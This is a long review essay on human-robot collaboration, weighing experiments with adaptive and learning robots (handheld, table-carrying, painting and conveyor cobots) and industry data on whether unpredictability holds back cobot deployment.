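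Mistakes also did very little harm in this experiment, because a robot that set off for the wrong task wasted a fraction of a second and could not hurt anyone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may not help everywhere. In manufacturing, where managers can schedule and divide the work in advance, they cite research that found people preferred a robot that took the lead and gave them instructions.

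### A handheld robot that obeys or rebels

*Rebellion and Obedience* (Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas, 2019) describes a handheld robot that infers what its user will do next. It has a handle with a trigger and a tip that can move on its own. Participants copied a pattern of blocks on a television screen by pointing the tip at virtual blocks to pick them up and put them down. An eye tracker on the robot recorded where they looked. A classifier, trained on recordings of 16 other people, used the previous four seconds of gaze data to estimate which block or location each participant would choose next.

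They then analysed data from 18 people who used the robot in three modes. In one, the tip moved to the target the person was most likely to want. In another, it rebelled by moving to the target they were least likely to want. In the third, it moved to a random target. The researchers told participants only that the robot would move and try to help.

People reported significantly more frustration with the rebellious robot than with the obedient one (p = 0.019 in the paper's table, but 0.19 in its text). Frustration with the random robot fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The modes had no significant effect on overall workload or on the number of blocks people completed per minute, but a sample of 18 could easily miss a modest effect.

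The obedient and rebellious robots used the same hidden estimate and followed equally fixed rules, so hidden information alone cannot explain why the rebellious robot frustrated people more. The obvious difference is that the obedient robot usually did what people wanted. This supports the idea that people sometimes need to predict only that a robot will help them reach their goal.

Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas measured frustration, workload and speed, but did not test what people expected the robot to do. The only evidence about predictability comes from participants' comments. One complained that the random robot started moving "in an unpredictable way". Another found the rebellious robot easier because "I did not have to think much", and some people began to follow its lead. This also made it hard to check whether the robot had inferred a person's choice correctly, because someone who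 sees the robot heading for a block may decide to choose that block after all. The researchers used frustration as indirect evidence that the robot had guessed correctly.

*Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) proposes using a person's frustration as a signal. The robot sometimes deliberately does the opposite of what it thinks the person wants, and if the person gets frustrated, the robot can be more confident that its estimate was right. This would help the robot predict the person but make the robot harder for the person to predict. The worker would have to allow for deliberate opposition as well as mistakes, and could not tell them apart from the robot's movement alone. Such a test might be tolerable with virtual blocks, but it would be reckless with a steel plate.

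### When the person changes their mind

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a robot for a cook who may switch recipes halfway through. The robot keeps several subsets of the cook's past actions, each a possible set of the actions that are still relevant. After every new action, it checks whether any subset fits a known way of making one of 30 recipes. If none fits, it infers that the cook has switched.

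The robot then has to decide which earlier actions still count toward the new dish. It discards the most specific ones first, because actions that many recipes share, such as chopping vegetables, are more likely to be useful. It keeps up to three plausible histories and plans ahead from each. It also prefers jobs that many recipes need. This leaves the more distinctive jobs to the cook, which makes the cook's next choice more informative.

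Ghose and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooks with 870 combinations of first and second recipe. When the cook switched recipes, their method identified the new goal sooner than the methods they compared it with, and the cook and robot wasted fewer steps. They also demonstrated it on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. They ran no user study and scored only the robot's predictions of the human, so they did not directly test whether a person could predict the robot.

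Knowing one's own goal is also not enough to predict the robot when that goal has just changed. A cook who switches from making a smoothie to making a parfait does not know whether the robot has detected the change. In the demonstration, the robot detected it when the cook put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. A cook who understood the method could make such a move early as a signal. One who did not would only find that the robot's help changed some time after their own plan had. Faster detection shortens this period of uncertainty, but it does not show the person when the period has ended.

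### An arm that reacts to distance

The 2024 study *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* is about making work beside an industrial arm more comfortable. Its abstract describes robots that can "read" human cognitive states, but the arm in the experiment responded only to where the person was. As the person came closer, the arm slowed through four speed levels, from full speed down to 30%. It also changed its path to avoid a collision if the person came within 40 cm. The researchers recorded participants' pupil size as a sign of mental workload, but the robot did not use this data.

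The experiment is a useful contrast because the robot adjusted to its partner but had almost no hidden human state to infer. The person and the robot could both observe the distance between them. The researchers also explained the rule to all 16 participants and let them try it out by moving towards the arm and away from it.

Participants then assembled a small Lego model near the arm and handed it over. Fifteen of the 16 preferred the adaptive arm to one that always moved at full speed, and participants reported a lower workload with it. The researchers did not measure predictability, and only two participants mentioned it. One liked the predictability of the full-speed arm, while the other found the adaptive arm more predictable.

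It is also unclear whether people liked the adaptation or just the slower movement. The adaptive arm averaged 67% of the other arm's speed, and the researchers did not test an arm that was always slow. The slower movement did not delay the handover, because the schedule included spare time. Three of the 15 who preferred the adaptive arm said they would probably choose the faster one if they had a demanding performance target.

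The researchers recommend investigating pupil size as a direct trigger for changes in the robot's behaviour. That would turn a visible variable into a hidden one that is particularly awkward for the worker, because people's ratings of their own workload did not significantly predict their pupil size in the researchers' data. Even a worker who paid close attention to how hard the job felt might not be able to tell why the arm had slowed down.

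### Revealing the robot's next action

The most direct response to a hidden variable is to show it to the person, which a robot can do through its movement. Fisac and colleagues extend t-predictability from sequences of actions to continuous motion. In their version, the robot moves early to a point from which every alternative to its intended path would be much worse. Given two passages, for example, it takes the narrower one, because an observer can then predict the rest of its path more accurately. A plate-carrying arm could similarly move early to a position from which only one set of pins makes sense.

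Communicating through motion requires no extra equipment, and Fisac and colleagues note that a busy factory may be a poor place for spoken or written messages. If a robot has inferred the wrong goal, an early movement towards the wrong pins also shows the worker the mistake in time to correct it. However, the movement is less direct, and in a short task this drawback may outweigh the benefit, as it apparently did for the transparent robot in the block-stacking study.

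The stacking arm could have shown its type with a lamp instead of using blocks to communicate it. People who noticed and understood the lamp would have known the type every time, rather than identifying it correctly 75% of the time. But knowing the type would not have helped them predict the opaque robot, whose type did not affect its choice of block.

People may also miss information that is visible to them, as the Strasbourg crew missed their rate of descent. In the industrial arm study, five of the 16 participants said they had not consciously noticed any adaptation while assembling the Lego model, even though the researchers had explained it to them and they had tried it.

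Projecting the planned path onto the workbench would show the robot's action instead of its state, where the worker is more likely to be looking. Some evidence suggests that displaying a plan can help, though the measure was again performance. Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas cite earlier work with handheld robots in which cooperative performance rose significantly when the robot communicated its plans, for instance on an attached display.

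A projected plan is useful only while the robot keeps to it. Haninger and colleagues' plate-carrying controller planned only 0.6 seconds ahead before replanning, so projecting its plan would give the worker little warning. To make the projection useful, a designer might have to commit the robot to its plan for a second or two. The robot would then respond later when the worker changed direction, and would lose some of the flexibility that inference was meant to provide.

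### Letting the person confirm or correct the estimate

A display lets the worker see a wrong estimate but does not fix it. In *How to be Helpful?*, Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017) combined a display with a way to correct the robot. Their two-armed robot helps a person build a miniature table by fetching parts, tidying up and holding pieces steady. It cannot directly observe whether the person wants a piece held, so it maintains a probability for each preference and plans accordingly. A screen on its head shows its internal state and intentions, and the person can press a button on its arm to signal an error.

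Mangin and colleagues argue that constant positive feedback would take time and mental effort, so people should give feedback only when the robot asks for it or gets something wrong. In one experimental condition, they tell the person to prefer that the robot not hold pieces, but they do not tell the robot. If it holds a piece anyway, the person presses a button, and the robot revises its estimate of the person's preference and replans during the same task.

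This kind of correction suits preferences that last. The table needs 16 screws, so a single press early on could prevent many unwanted attempts to hold a piece. A goal that changes with every placement is different, because each wrong guess needs its own correction. The person also has to notice the mistake in time, and the accuracy of the handheld robot's predictions shows how difficult this can be. The figures below are for predictions of where a person would place a block, in cases with four to six suitable locations:

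| Time before the placement | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions in 20 placements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 64% | about 7 |
| 1.5 seconds | 80% | about 4 |
| Just before | 93% | about 1 |

If the robot announced its guess 1.5 seconds before a placement, the person would have some time to object, but the guess would be wrong about four times in 20. Waiting until just before the placement would reduce that to about one in 20 but leave the person almost no time to stop the robot.

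Asking for confirmation each time removes the need to react quickly, but at 1.5 seconds the person would have to answer 20 questions to catch four mistakes. A robot that waits for an explicit answer is also much more like a tool. It is easier to predict because the person's answer determines what it does, but its inference does little more than suggest the first option. A possible compromise is for the robot to show its guess early and wait to move until its estimate is more certain. This gives the person time to object, but the robot loses part of the head start it gained by guessing.

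## Experiments with robots that learn their partner

If people predict a learning robot better in the tenth round than in the first, the robot may have become easier to predict, or the people may have got used to it. *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* uses two groups to separate these explanations. One group works first with a robot that always moves in a straight line to its goal, then with one that keeps updating how it moves. The other group works with them in the opposite order. The straight-line robot never changes, so any improvement in predicting it must come from the person.

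Researchers who build learning robots have more often measured performance and trust than people's ability to predict the robot. To judge what their results imply about prediction, we need to know what the robot could change and when.

### A robot that chooses between insisting and giving way

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies a robot that changes its behavior during the task. A person and a simulated robot carry a table out of a room. The robot does this better facing the door, because its forward sensor then has a clear view. The person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way. If the two turn it in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

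The robot plans with the model of human adaptability described earlier, which Nikolaidis and colleagues call the bounded-memory adaptation model. In this version, the person takes the robot's plan to be the one it followed most often in the last k steps, and switches to it with probability α. The robot doesn't know α, so it gives equal probability to five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and updates these probabilities after each step. If one ignores the small allowance the model makes for random moves, the arithmetic is as follows:

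| What the person has done | Probability that they never adapt (α = 0) | Chance that they switch at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 50% |
| Refused once | 40% | 25% |
| Refused twice | 53% | 17% |
| Switched at the first opportunity | 0% | 75% |

The robot uses this estimate to decide whether to insist. The table stays stuck if the robot insists with someone who never yields, and the team does the job the worse way if it gives way to someone who would have yielded. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this mutual adaptation, but they computed a single policy in advance covering every estimate the robot might reach, so it is inference in the stricter sense. The person sees a robot that insists for a few steps and may then give way.

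The robot's behavior depended on how many steps it assumed the person remembered. In a pilot study with 30 people, it assumed a one-step memory. In 23% of cases, the two kept swapping plans, much as the two-learner model predicts for a disagreement about plans. Suppose the person wants plan B and the robot wants plan A. Both give way at once, so they still disagree. When the person goes back to B, which was the robot's plan a step earlier, the robot concludes that the person is following its lead and insists on A. Some participants strongly disliked this. When the robot assumed a three-step memory, it correctly interpreted the return to B as stubbornness and gave way.

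The main experiment used the three-step version. The 69 participants, recruited online, clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The researchers started with the table slightly rotated so that the worse goal looked closer, and excluded anyone who preferred the robot's goal anyway. Some participants worked with the adaptive robot, some with a robot that always insisted, and some with a robot that had first learned their preference.

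In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison with a real robot arm. Each of 51 people chose one of two bottles and steered the arm towards it with a joystick, three times. The joystick only sent requests, which the robot could have ignored. The researchers therefore gave the robot a reward of 11 for reaching its own preferred bottle and 10 for the other, with a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which it seemed to be heading for a different bottle from the person.

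With these numbers, whether a stubborn person gets their way depends on when they show their stubbornness. If the person is sure where the arm is going and never yields, the robot loses 1.28 points over four steps of disagreement, more than the 1 extra point it gets for reaching its preferred bottle instead of the other. Over three steps it loses only 0.96, so a robot three steps from its goal does better to insist (ignoring the slight discount on later rewards). In simulations, some stubborn users who first moved straight ahead ended up at the robot's bottle because the arm was already close to it by the time their preference was clear.

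| How the robot behaves | Table task: teams that finished at the robot's goal | Bottle task: teams that finished at the robot's goal in the last trial |
|---|---|---|
| Always insists | All | All |
| Insists, but gives way to people who don't adapt | 57% | 56% |
| Follows the person's preference | 26% | 12% at most |

On the researchers' measure, the adaptive robot scored higher than the robot that followed people and lower than the one that ignored them. But in the bottle task, the "better" bottle was whichever one the person had not chosen, so the score measured how often people gave up their choice, not how much time or effort the team saved.

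### Trust in a robot that gives way

People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that always insisted, although the difference was only just significant in the table task (p = 0.048). In the bottle task, trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was not significantly different from trust in the robot that followed people's preferences. But Nikolaidis and colleagues had told people working with either of these two robots that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They did not warn people working with the insistent robot, which may explain some of that group's lower trust.

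Trust is also a poor measure of how well people can predict a robot. The insistent robot always went to the bottle that the person had not chosen, so it should have been the easiest to predict after one trial, yet people trusted it least. In the questionnaires, people judged whether the robot was trustworthy, responsive and reasonable, but they weren't asked to predict what it would do next.

The best evidence about prediction comes from two further experiments by Nikolaidis and colleagues. In one, 43 people carried the table in four trials. After the second trial, the researchers reset the robot's estimate, so it began by insisting on its plan again, even with people it had just given way to. People who had refused to adapt trusted the robot more after the first two trials than before, but only 13% of them switched to its plan in the last two, although the researchers had expected the extra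 trust to make people more willing to follow it. These people had also become more confident that they could complete the task, and probably saw no reason to change a method that had worked.

In the other experiment, 58 people carried the table twice and then met the robot in a simulated hallway. The robot moved to the same side as the person, so one of the two had to step aside. Of the people who had not adapted to the robot while carrying the table, 79% did not adapt in the hallway either. According to the researchers, a large majority expected the robot to give way as it had before. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

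This is evidence against the claim that people cannot predict a robot that adapts to them. After two short trials, some participants had worked out how the robot would respond to resistance, and they applied what they had learned to a different task. The evidence is limited because people gave their explanations afterwards, and their behaviour in the first task accounted for only about 12% of the variation in their behaviour in the second. Some may have resisted the robot both times out of stubbornness, not because they predicted its response.

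They had also learned the robot's behavior only imprecisely. They expected it to give way eventually but could not know at which step. In a hallway, guessing the timing wrong causes only a brief delay. But a worker pushing against a robot that carries a steel plate would need to know exactly when the robot will stop resisting, because the plate may then lurch forward.

People who had yielded in the table task knew less about the robot, because they had never seen it give way. In the hallway, half of them yielded again. Two workers could therefore use the same robot for a week and describe it quite differently if only one of them had resisted it. Predictability also defeats part of this robot's purpose, since it can't easily guide people to a better plan once they know it will give way.

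### Changes made between rounds

A robot can instead make its changes before the work begins or between rounds. In cross-training, a method borrowed from human teams, the partners swap roles. In the version used for the table task, the robot and the person first perform their own roles and then switch. After the switch, the robot uses the person's actions to revise its estimate of what the person wants, and it recalculates its plan before the two do the task together.

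*Human-robot cross-training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) compared this method with standard reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from rewards, in an experiment with 36 people. Afterwards, people who had swapped roles with the robot spent less time idle and more time moving simultaneously with it. MIT News reported that they were also far more likely to say the robot had done the task according to their preferences.

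The evidence that the partners' expectations agreed is less direct. The same report describes much lower uncertainty after cross-training, but this was the robot's uncertainty about what the person would do next. The later journal version, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, gives the robot a model of its own actions and the human actions it expects, and argues that this model can be compared quantitatively with a person's knowledge of the two roles. Such a comparison can show whether the partners agree about who does what and in which order, but not whether the person knows how fast the arm will move.

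Cross-training may well help the person predict the robot too. While doing the robot's job, the person shows it the behaviour they want, and they can later anticipate the robot by remembering what they did. But the robots in the comparison group had also learned from their partners. The experiment therefore shows that one way of teaching a robot worked better than another, but not whether a robot that never learned would have been easier to predict.

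*Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) did include a robot that never changed. The paper's system, RAPIDDS, plans a round of work, records what the person does, and revises the plan only between rounds. In the test task, the person opens a vice and secures a workpiece in it while a robot arm collects paint from a tray on the left and another on the right. Either partner can then brush on the paint. A person who secures the workpiece with their left hand is in the arm's way when it is at the left tray, but the robot has to choose the order of the trays before it can see which hand the person will use.

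The planner looks for the schedule and movements with the lowest value of

time to finish + γ × expected closeness + λ × lack of variety

Expected closeness is highest where the robot's path is likely to meet the person's, and it falls exponentially with distance. The variety term favors plans that divide the work differently in early rounds, so that the planner can collect data on the person doing different jobs. This may improve later plans, but it makes the early rounds harder for the person to predict.

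The weight γ affects what the robot does before it knows its partner. Cuellar and colleagues demonstrated three settings with a person who used their left hand. With γ at 12, the arm chose a tray at random and could get in the person's way. With γ at 25, it took a longer path around them, and at 85 it waited until they had secured the workpiece. Once it had learned which hand the person used, it settled on the same order at all three settings, going to the left-hand tray first while the person was still opening the vice. A worker would therefore have to get used to a change of plan, but could then expect the new plan to last.

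In the user study, 32 people each worked for seven rounds with each of four systems, with the order balanced across people. One system learned both where the person moved and how long they took, one learned only their movements, one learned only their timing, and one learned nothing. Cuellar and colleagues compared the first round with the average of the last three. Learning people's movements significantly reduced expected closeness, and learning their timing significantly reduced the time cost. People ranked the systems that learned their movements higher and were less likely to feel that the robot had got in their way.

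These results show that a robot can learn about its partner between rounds without making the collaboration worse, but the conditions were favourable. Before the comparison, participants practised for five to eight rounds until they performed consistently, and the researchers trained half of them to use each hand and half to brush quickly. In terms of the two-learner model, the human partner had mostly stopped learning by the time the robot began to adapt. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that RAPIDDS assumes consistent behaviour, which fatigue or a reaction to the robot could disrupt.

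Participants were also not asked which tray the arm would visit next. A person may complain less about interference because they know where the arm is going, or because it goes somewhere they don't need to be. The lower expected closeness shows that the second reason is at least partly true.

### A library of policies for different workers

In a factory with several shifts, a robot may have to adjust to a new partner every few hours. Görür, Rosman and Albayrak (2019), in *Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots*, argue that the robot should reuse existing policies instead of learning a new one for each person. Learning would take time, and the trial and error could be dangerous and frustrating for the worker.

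One robot works at a simulated conveyor belt, where products need inspecting and storing. Before each task, it chooses a policy from a library based on its estimate of the worker's expertise, stamina, attention and willingness to collaborate. It keeps this policy until the task ends, then updates its estimate from what it observed. The robot aims to complete more tasks successfully and receive fewer warnings from the worker. In simulation, it was more efficient and collaborated more naturally than the best single policy in the library.

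The workers in that study were computer models, so the study cannot show whether people would notice a change of policy. Görür, Rosman and colleagues (*FABRIC*, 2021) later tested the approach with people and a physical robot. They report that it worked for hours without stopping and improved efficiency, perceived collaboration and trust. They conclude that this kind of adaptation is key to the long-term use of cobots, almost the opposite of the claim that it is an obstacle.

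A library could in principle help people predict the robot. People in the force-field experiments learned faster when the same force kept returning, so a worker might learn to recognise a few familiar policies. However, Görür and colleagues designed their 2019 library to suit different kinds of worker, not to make the robot easier to predict, and generated its policies by randomly varying the probabilities in a base model. Under each policy, the robot also estimates during the task whether the worker is available, motivated and capable, so the worker has to deal with a hidden estimate within each task as well as changes of policy between tasks.

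A smaller library of policies would probably be easier for workers to learn, especially if the policies were easy to tell apart and a display showed the current one before each task. But fewer workers would get a policy that suited them closely.

### When both partners keep learning

Participants in the painting study had settled into a routine before the robot began to learn, whereas Van Zoelen, in *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (2025), studied teams in which both partners could keep changing. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, part of this research, defines co-adaptation as a process in which the partners change their behaviour or mental models concurrently. A person controlled the physical robot in that study, though it appeared to act by itself. Van Zoelen's other studies used robots that learned from rewards, first a virtual one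 and then a physical one.

The teams usually found a way of working, used it for a while, then abruptly changed to another. An event in the task often triggered the change. In *Becoming Team Members*, the study with the virtual robot, sudden changes were the largest group of adaptations, and they often came after one partner discovered something, expected something or was surprised.

This differs from the placement model, in which both partners correct a fixed fraction of every miss. A person can learn what to expect from a robot while the team's way of working is stable, but a sudden change can make much of that knowledge useless. A surprise may also lead the team to a better way of working, so a robot that never surprised its partner might leave the team stuck with its first solution.

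The people and the learning robots could not always keep up a successful way of working, so some teams performed poorly. Van Zoelen suggests that this may be partly because the partners could not communicate about the ways of working they had found. She therefore gave people an interface for recording those they wanted to reuse, so that the robot could follow them when the same situation came up again.

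Teams with this interface improved more over time than teams without it, though the advantage did not last in more complex situations. People also rated the collaboration much more positively, but they tended to use the interface to direct the machine, which disrupted the mutual adaptation that van Zoelen wanted to support. The comparison teams also had adaptive machines, so the result does not show that a fixed machine would have done better. It suggests that many people, if they can, prefer to decide what an adaptive partner will do.

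### Which kinds of adaptation the claim fits

These experiments support the worry about adaptation most clearly when both partners can change their behavior during the same task. In the table-carrying pilot, the partners got in each other's way because each responded to a plan that the other had just abandoned. Similarly, learning teams in van Zoelen's research could lose a successful way of working before both partners had learned to rely on it.

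The claim is much weaker for a robot that changes between rounds to suit a person with stable habits, as RAPIDDS does. It is also weaker for a robot that learns during training and then follows a fixed plan, as in cross-training. A robot that insists and then gives way falls in between, because people can learn its general pattern but may still misjudge when it will change.

These experiments don't prove that changing the robot's behavior between rounds is better than changing it during them, because they differed in much more than timing. Cuellar and colleagues expect robots in real use to benefit from both. A direct test would give two groups the same learning robot. The robot would apply each update immediately for one group and wait until the next round for the other. A third group would spend just as long with a robot that never changed. The researchers would occasionally pause the work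 and ask participants what the robot was about to do.

Such a test would also have to last longer than most of these sessions. People had two trials with each robot in the main table-carrying experiment, three in the bottle task and seven rounds in the painting study. In the reaching experiments, people corrected about 9% of an error at first and up to 30% after consistent practice. At those rates, people who forgot nothing would learn 25% to 66% of a robot's response in three rounds and 48% to 92% in seven. These estimates are rough and use rates from a different kind of task, but seven rounds seem barely enough to learn one version of a robot. The claim is about people who have learned a robot well and then have to relearn it, so short sessions probably underestimate how much a change disrupts people.

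In the table-carrying, bottle and painting experiments, no one had to hold an object while a robot pushed on it, either. RAPIDDS changed the order of its jobs, the path of its arm and who did the brushing, all of which people could see. A worker might not notice that a robot has lowered its damping until the plate moves too far. Designers therefore have better evidence for letting a cobot change which tray it visits first than for letting it change how a plate responds to a push. They should be especially reluctant to let it change that response while someone is holding the plate.

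## What factories, surveys and accident records say about obstacles

Poor predictability is the main obstacle to joint work between people and robots only if it prevents more joint work than any other obstacle does. Joint work is still rare in factories, so it is hard to find out what prevents it.

### How many cobots work jointly with a person

Cobots made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots that companies installed in 2023, according to *How Robots Work Alongside Humans* by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs* reports just over 11,000 new cobots in 2017, or 2.8% of new robots, and more than 64,500 in 2024, or nearly 12%. In North America, cobots accounted for nearly 20% of the robots that companies ordered in 2025 and 28.6% of those ordered in the fourth quarter, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders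 Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026), though these figures count orders rather than installations. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the total number of industrial robots in operation at 5 million in 2025.

These figures count a type of machine, regardless of how it is used. They include a force-limited arm that loads a lathe all night with nobody nearby, but exclude a large conventional robot that stops so that a worker can fit a part, even though *Collaborative Robots*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), shows both kinds of machine in collaborative applications. The early counts were also rough. *IFR publishes collaborative industrial robot definition and estimates supply* estimated that cobots made up 4% of new robots in 2017, a figure the federation later cut to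 2.8%.

The International Federation of Robotics sorts collaborative applications by how closely the person and the robot work together. At the closest level, which it calls responsive collaboration, the robot adapts to the worker's movements in real time, as the plate-carrying arm does. Members reported in the federation's *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) that the most common arrangement was a shared workspace in which the robot and the employee did their tasks one after the other.

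That seems to have changed only slowly. In its more recent account of cobots beside people, the federation says many setups need no direct interaction, and it still describes robots that respond to workers in real time as something new sensors and artificial intelligence will make possible. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, citing the federation, says a large share of cobots are still not in true collaboration. *Human-Robot Interaction Challenges in the Workplace*, by Hoffman, Kshirsagar and Law, calls robots that interact with people in everyday workplaces "virtually nonexistent", though it notes that some factories are experimenting with closer interaction.

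These accounts agree on the direction but give no percentage. If we assume that one in ten of the cobots sold in 2024 worked on a part at the same time as a person, that would be about 6,500 robots, or a little over 1% of all industrial robots installed that year. Only some of those would respond to the person's force or movement, and even fewer would infer anything about the person or learn from them.

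Surveys of workers give a number that sounds higher, but it measures reported use. According to EU-OSHA, 10% of industry respondents to the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey reported using cobots in their workplace. Workers on three different shifts can all report the same arm, and a respondent may call any unfenced robot a cobot. Around 2018, the federation's members reported that their customers were confused about what a cobot was.

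Growing sales show that whatever obstacles exist have not stopped firms from buying cobots. But a cobot that repeats a fixed program is about as predictable as a robot can be, so strong sales of these cobots are not evidence against the claim about predictability.

### What people report from the factory floor

Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues interviewed nine manufacturing experts for *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020). The experts said most interaction with cobots was low-level, such as pressing a start or stop button, and that cobots were rarely redeployed to new jobs. They also thought workers would need traditional robotics skills to use cobots more collaboratively. A worker who presses start has to predict whether the program will run, where the arm will go and when it will finish, and can learn all of this quickly through repetition.

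In *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (2015), Sauppé and Mutlu looked more directly at how workers anticipate a robot. They observed and interviewed people at three manufacturing sites that used Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen for a face. The screen showed a pair of eyes designed to look towards the place where an arm was about to move. Workers treated the robot as a social being and relied on such cues to understand its actions. Sauppé and Mutlu found these cues critical to workers feeling safe near it.

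This is good evidence that workers want to know what a robot will do next, even when its job hardly varies. It also suggests that a fairly simple cue can give them this information. It is weaker evidence about obstacles to deployment, because all three sites had already bought and deployed the robot. To learn whether unpredictability prevents deployment, researchers would have to ask firms that decided not to deploy a robot.

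For *Boundary Crossings* (2019), Pietrykowski and Folster interviewed owners, managers, engineers and production workers at three car makers and suppliers near Detroit. One of the two researchers sells cobots for a living, so the cases lean towards successes. A large car maker used cobots with cameras to find oil leaks and badly seated electrical connectors. At its truck plant, two cobots checked 65 points on a vehicle in 25 seconds. A small supplier of powertrain parts installed 12 cobots in four years and recovered the cost of the first in four months. It raised output on its large projects from about 1,600 parts a day to 3,400, partly by running a third shift with the lights off.

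A robot that works in the dark has no human partner to surprise. In both firms, robots took over inspection or handling from people, who then maintained, programmed or checked the robots. Pietrykowski and Folster describe the car maker's difficulty as its relationship with its unionised workforce. Another large customer had failed to introduce robots because workers did not trust how the company would use them in future, and perfectly predictable motion would not have changed that.

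One episode does concern motion. At a demonstration in 2014, the car maker's engineers, who had never seen a cobot at work, all moved away from the table. When the arm hit a person in its path, it stopped at once, which impressed them. They had learned that the arm stops when it hits someone. People can't use this rule to predict where the arm will go, but it can make a wrong guess much less harmful. For a light arm with a blunt gripper, the rule may be most of what a bystander needs to know.

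For *Communicating Through Avatars in Industry 5.0*, Klein, Prajod and colleagues (2025) held a focus group with a cobot worker, a training manager and an ergonomics manager from a German manufacturer that uses cobots. Each had first assembled gearboxes with a cobot that ran slowly, then fast, then at the person's own pace, while an animated figure on a screen made comments. They wanted the robot in a more accessible position to make handovers smoother. The worker said he could not decide to stop after 300 engines and go home, no matter how often the animated figure told him to.

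Both managers rejected recording any data about workers or passing it on. A robot that infers a partner's fatigue or stress has to measure that person in some way, so a firm might turn it down over privacy before anyone asked whether its behaviour was predictable. Three people from one company are too few to show how common this objection is. The researchers also asked them mainly about the animated figure, so the absence of complaints about the arm's motion means little.

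### Where each obstacle stands

Few of these sources were designed to rank obstacles, but together they indicate which ones arise in practice. The table also includes *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), an assessment of large learned control models.

| Obstacle | International Federation of Robotics, position paper | Pietrykowski and Folster, three firms | Klein and colleagues, focus group | Kube and colleagues, learned control |
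|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety approval | The user must assess the whole application, including tools and parts | Force limits allowed a demonstration without guards | Wanted help in following safety rules | Developers must build safety in systematically |
| Cycle time | A fenced robot stays the better choice where speed and precision matter most | Output roughly doubled at the small supplier | Production targets leave little freedom over pace | Control must run in real time |
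| Cost | Rises with the amount of integration | First cobot paid for itself in four months | No estimate | Integration must be cost-effective |
| Programming | Easy for simple jobs, specialists needed for complex ones | The supplier wanted robots its own staff could reprogram | Wanted help when errors occur | Reducing this effort is a main purpose of the models |
| Acceptance | Not given as an obstacle | Distrust of future use defeated one introduction | Managers opposed recording | Part of the need for better interaction |
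| Predictability | Real-time response makes motion "not completely predictable" | Engineers backed away from their first cobot | Wanted smoother handovers | Safe operation under uncertainty is still missing |

Money and speed appear as reasons for choosing one robot over another. Predictability comes up mostly when someone is considering a more responsive robot than firms now use. Counting the rows would be misleading, because the federation was advising buyers, Pietrykowski and Folster were describing completed purchases, and Klein and colleagues were asking about a face on a screen.

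Of the sources here, the International Federation of Robotics' position paper comes closest to an industry statement that unpredictability holds back collaboration. The federation says that a robot that adjusts to a worker's movement, for example by turning its gripper to match the angle at which the worker presents a part, is not completely predictable, so the user must make sure that every movement it could make meets the safety requirements. But the federation explains why such robots are unlikely to appear soon in most manufacturing by citing sectors that depend on precision and repeatability for their productivity. A manufacturer may want the same movement every time because the product requires it, whether or not a worker is present.

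The requirement to check every possible movement also limits speed. The invented arm with variable damping behaves like a 10 kg mass, and its damping lies between 20 and 100 newton-seconds per metre, depending on what it has inferred. Suppose the arm must coast no more than 2 cm after the worker lets go. At a damping of 100, it can move at 20 cm per second. If the damping might be anywhere in the range, a safety assessor has to plan for 20, so the arm can move at only 4 cm per second. The manager then rejects it as five times too slow. An obstacle survey would record the reason as cycle time, even though the arm was slow because its damping was hidden.

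### When predictability goes by another name

One defence of the claim is that many obstacles listed as safety or trust problems are really failures of prediction. EU-OSHA's list of cobot hazards partly supports this argument. It puts unexpected robot movements under collisions, unclear signals under interface design, workers' poor understanding of robot behaviour under training, and mistrust after false alarms or malfunctions under psychosocial risks. A questionnaire with one box for each heading would split a single problem among four boxes and might have no box for predictability.

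Standard questionnaires do little to separate them. In *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-robot Collaboration*, Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2016) collected people's opinions about working with an industrial robot and used them to write candidate questions. They then put the questions to participants who had used three types of industrial robot, and used a statistical analysis to reduce the questions to ten items in three groups.

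| Group | Items | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and pick-up speed | 2 | Discomfort with the way the robot moved, unease at the speed of its gripper |
| Safe cooperation | 4 | Feeling safe, expecting not to be hurt, not feeling intimidated by the robot's size |
| Reliability of robot and gripper | 4 | Confidence that the gripper will hold the part and that the robot will do its job |

The two motion items are about comfort, and none of the ten items measures whether the worker could predict what the robot would do next. The closest is about relying on the robot to do what it is supposed to do. A worker could agree with that without knowing whether the arm will go to the left-hand or the right-hand pins. Someone might also predict a fast arm's path exactly and still find it unpleasant to sit beside. An engineer can therefore infer from a low trust score that something is wrong, but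 not whether making the robot's next move clearer would fix it.

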